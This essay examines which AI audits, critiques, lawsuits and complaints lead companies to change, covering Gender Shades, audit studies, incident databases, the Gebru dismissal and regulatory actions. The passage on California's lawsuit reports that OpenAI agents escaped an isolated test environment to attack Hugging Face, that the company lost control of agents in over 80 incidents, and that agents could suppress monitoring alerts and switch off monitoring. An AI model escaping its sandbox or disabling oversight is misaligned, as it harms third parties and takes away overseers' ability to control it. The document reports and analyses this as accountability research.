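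Even in face analysis, the fix was narrow. In 2019 NIST tested programs that check whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Progress at guessing gender had not solved the problem in this related task, and a language model performs thousands of tasks. IBM also created a new harm in its response by building a more diverse dataset from Flickr photos without asking the people in them.

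Better accuracy could not satisfy people who opposed any police use of face recognition. In June 2020, during protests over racial equity, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. Critics had cited *Gender Shades* in earlier campaigns against sales to the police, but given the timing, the protests probably mattered more.

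### Which audits lead to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar patterns across many audits. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system, meant to help hold somebody to account. It collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments.

Birhane and colleagues found the word "accountability" in only 14% of the abstracts of papers that audited a product, model or algorithm, and in 9% of those that audited a dataset. "Bias" appeared in 32.5% and 39.1%, respectively. An abstract can demand change without using the word "accountability", but when they read the papers, they also found that academics rarely attached concrete demands to their results.

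Academic audits tended to bring the most visible changes when they publicly named a company or product and the press, activists and regulators then took them up. Outside universities, journalists had the most impact. Their investigations contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its tools for targeting housing advertisements, and to the end of an American system for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners also won in court. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. In each case, a particular organisation or government had to respond to a specific demand.

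This probably overstates how well a typical news investigation works, because the sample covered ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets. Change is also easiest to find where reporters are already looking, and a company that quietly fixes a fault after reading a paper leaves no public sign of it. Most of the papers predate the wide use of chatbots.

Still, the pattern helps explain why broad harm analyses seldom lead directly to a remedy. Weidinger and colleagues describe 21 risks of language models in general, so no single company has to answer for any of them. An auditor can use such an analysis to decide what to look for, but a company usually comes under pressure when somebody tests its product and publishes the result.

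### Responses in the news

Many critiques begin with an incident rather than a planned audit. Popchanovska and colleagues started with 9,705 entries in three AI incident databases and used a language model to extract the responses mentioned in one news article per entry. They could classify 6,893 entries. For almost all the rest, the model found no response, sometimes because the article did not describe an AI incident.

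Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the database, mentioned a type of response missing from the taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues built from 831 published mitigations. These entries make up 56% of all 9,705. The figure also includes investigations of the incident and support such as staff training, which differ less from the published mitigations. The table shows the other types.

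| Type of response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal action, regulation or law enforcement | 34–45% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Payments and market restrictions | 13–16% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Courts and regulators evidently play a large part in the public response to AI failures, although most catalogues of mitigations focus on what developers should do. The share of legal responses is probably too high, though, because the press is more likely to report a lawsuit than a software fix. The share of denials is probably too low, since a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Popchanovska and colleagues also used only the first article linked to each incident, so their data would often leave out a lawsuit filed a year later.

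These figures show which responses the press reported, not whether those responses reduced harm or even took place as announced. A promise to retrain a model counts the same as retraining it.

A case from Italy shows how quickly a regulator can get a response if it has the power to interrupt a service. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and reopened the service that spring, while maintaining that it complied with EU privacy law. The record does not show how much safer these changes made Italians' data.

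### Complaints from people who are not users

In April 2025, complaints from ChatGPT users helped OpenAI notice the flattery problem within days. Many people harmed by generative AI have no such way to alert the developer. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, often through deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of real people). False statements by a model, the most common cause of harm to users, contributed to 56.

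An earlier study of 639 incidents, covering all kinds of AI, had found the opposite, that most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, because people can use it to make things that hurt others. Their sample is biased toward harms that make good news stories, such as deepfakes, and away from slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which fall largely on users. The researchers also assumed the worst case when a report left the outcome unclear. Their result therefore describes reported incidents and may not hold for all harm.

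A company that sets its priorities by counting complaints can underestimate harm to people who don't use its product. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 users a bad recipe and 5% of them press the complaint button. In the same month, other users make fake nude pictures of 1,000 people who have no account, and 0.5% of those people find out which company to contact and complain. The company receives 500 complaints about recipes and five about the pictures, so the much less serious problem appears 100 times as large.

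A complaint form that anyone can use without an account would help, but the victim has to know whose form to fill in. Victims could find out from California's hidden disclosures, which name the provider, but not if the tool adds no disclosure. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude pictures, it ran on an open model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can use without any company's service. Those victims need a website that will remove the picture, or the police. People whose work a developer has copied without permission face a similar problem, and many have gone to court, which Li and colleagues call an indirect and inefficient route.

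Researchers can also look for complaints that never reach a company. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept about 575,000 that a language model classified as describing AI harms. They found concerns that expert lists had missed or treated too broadly, including distinct kinds of privacy violation. The method is fast, but when the researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept, about 30% did not fit their definition, though a later step was meant to remove such mistakes. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American, so a regulator could use the posts as an early warning but not as a measure of how common a harm is.

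### Critics inside and outside Google

Employees can see problems that users and outside auditors can't, but their employer controls their jobs and often what they publish. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*. Microsoft, one of the companies the paper named, improved its product. The outcome was very different at Google, where by late 2020 she was co-leading the ethical AI team and had written *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, Mitchell and others.

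Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment in December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, and said she had broken its rules on confidential files.

Google said it objected because the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. The objection had some merit on energy, since the paper's best-known emissions figure turned out to be far too high. But only Google had the data to show this, and it could have corrected the figure publicly and let the paper be published.

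*Gender Shades* identified an error that Microsoft could fix with better data, whereas *Stochastic Parrots* questioned whether companies such as Google should keep building larger models. That difference probably explains the companies' responses better than whether Gebru was an insider or an outsider. Birhane and colleagues similarly conclude that an audit's goal, target and publicity can matter more than who carries it out. Insiders get early access but have to persuade their managers and risk retaliation, while outsiders can choose their own questions but companies can refuse them data or ignore them.

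Google's attempt to stop the paper made it famous. *MIT Technology Review* described its contents in December 2020, three months before the conference where it appeared. Bender acknowledged in 2022 that the attention had not slowed the growth of models. In April of that year, Bloomberg reported that a new Google paper cited the work. The citation is evidence of some influence on Google's researchers, but not on its products.

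Whistleblower laws would probably not have changed the outcome. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, but a research paper about undocumented data and energy use doesn't fit either description well. Employees who want to publish such criticism still depend largely on their employer's rules.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

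A state can demand records that a company would never give a critic. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September. His office served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

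Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out the main allegations. About 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims.

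The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. California therefore did not need a new AI statute to act. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if each misled customer counted as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes in its practices, which could matter much more.

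In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Boone writes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The suit may therefore lead other developers to conclude that publishing less is safer.

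The suit also gives companies a reason to disclose more, because part of the case concerns incidents that OpenAI allegedly kept from the public. If OpenAI loses mainly because it misled people, openness will look like the safer policy. But if the most damaging evidence is its own safety research, companies will have a reason to do less of that research or keep it private. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, since companies could no longer avoid attention by staying silent.

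Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, as Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. These suits followed an attack or reported injuries, so they are better evidence that governments respond to incidents than that they respond to research.

### Outside auditors and audits as cover

Governments can also require audits. Birhane and colleagues note that New York City requires annual audits of AI hiring tools. California's SB 1119 will require independent audits of companion chatbots.

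Critics of auditing object that a company can use an audit as cover for doing nothing, which some of them call "audit washing". For example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what it would cover. Birhane and colleagues report that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. After a campaign group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, so the complaint may have influenced that decision more than the audit did.

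This is a strong objection to audits that a company controls, but weaker against auditing in general. *Gender Shades* was also an audit, and its authors chose the target, set the questions and published the results. A simple calculation shows how much publication can matter:

share of faults fixed = share found × share of those that the company fixes

Suppose an auditor with full access finds 80% of serious faults but reports only to the company, which fixes 20% of them. The audit then removes 16% of the faults. An outsider with little access might find only 30%, but if publicity makes the company fix 60% of those, 18% of the faults are removed, slightly more than with the private audit. An auditor who has full access and must also publish could get 48% removed. If publishing a fault would help attackers, the auditor could report it to a regulator first and publish after the company has fixed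 it.

An auditor from outside a company may still depend on it. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) treat reviews by independent firms as external audits, and note that the public trusts internal audits little, partly because companies rarely share the results. But Birhane and colleagues classify any auditor with a contract with the audited company as internal, including firms hired to meet a legal audit requirement. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one. The EU limits this problem for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, by requiring an assessment from a body that a member state has approved.

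Verma and colleagues define an audit as an evaluation against standards set in advance, and they list the lack of standard tools and measures among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Until these exist, a company can agree with its auditor to check only what it already knows will pass.
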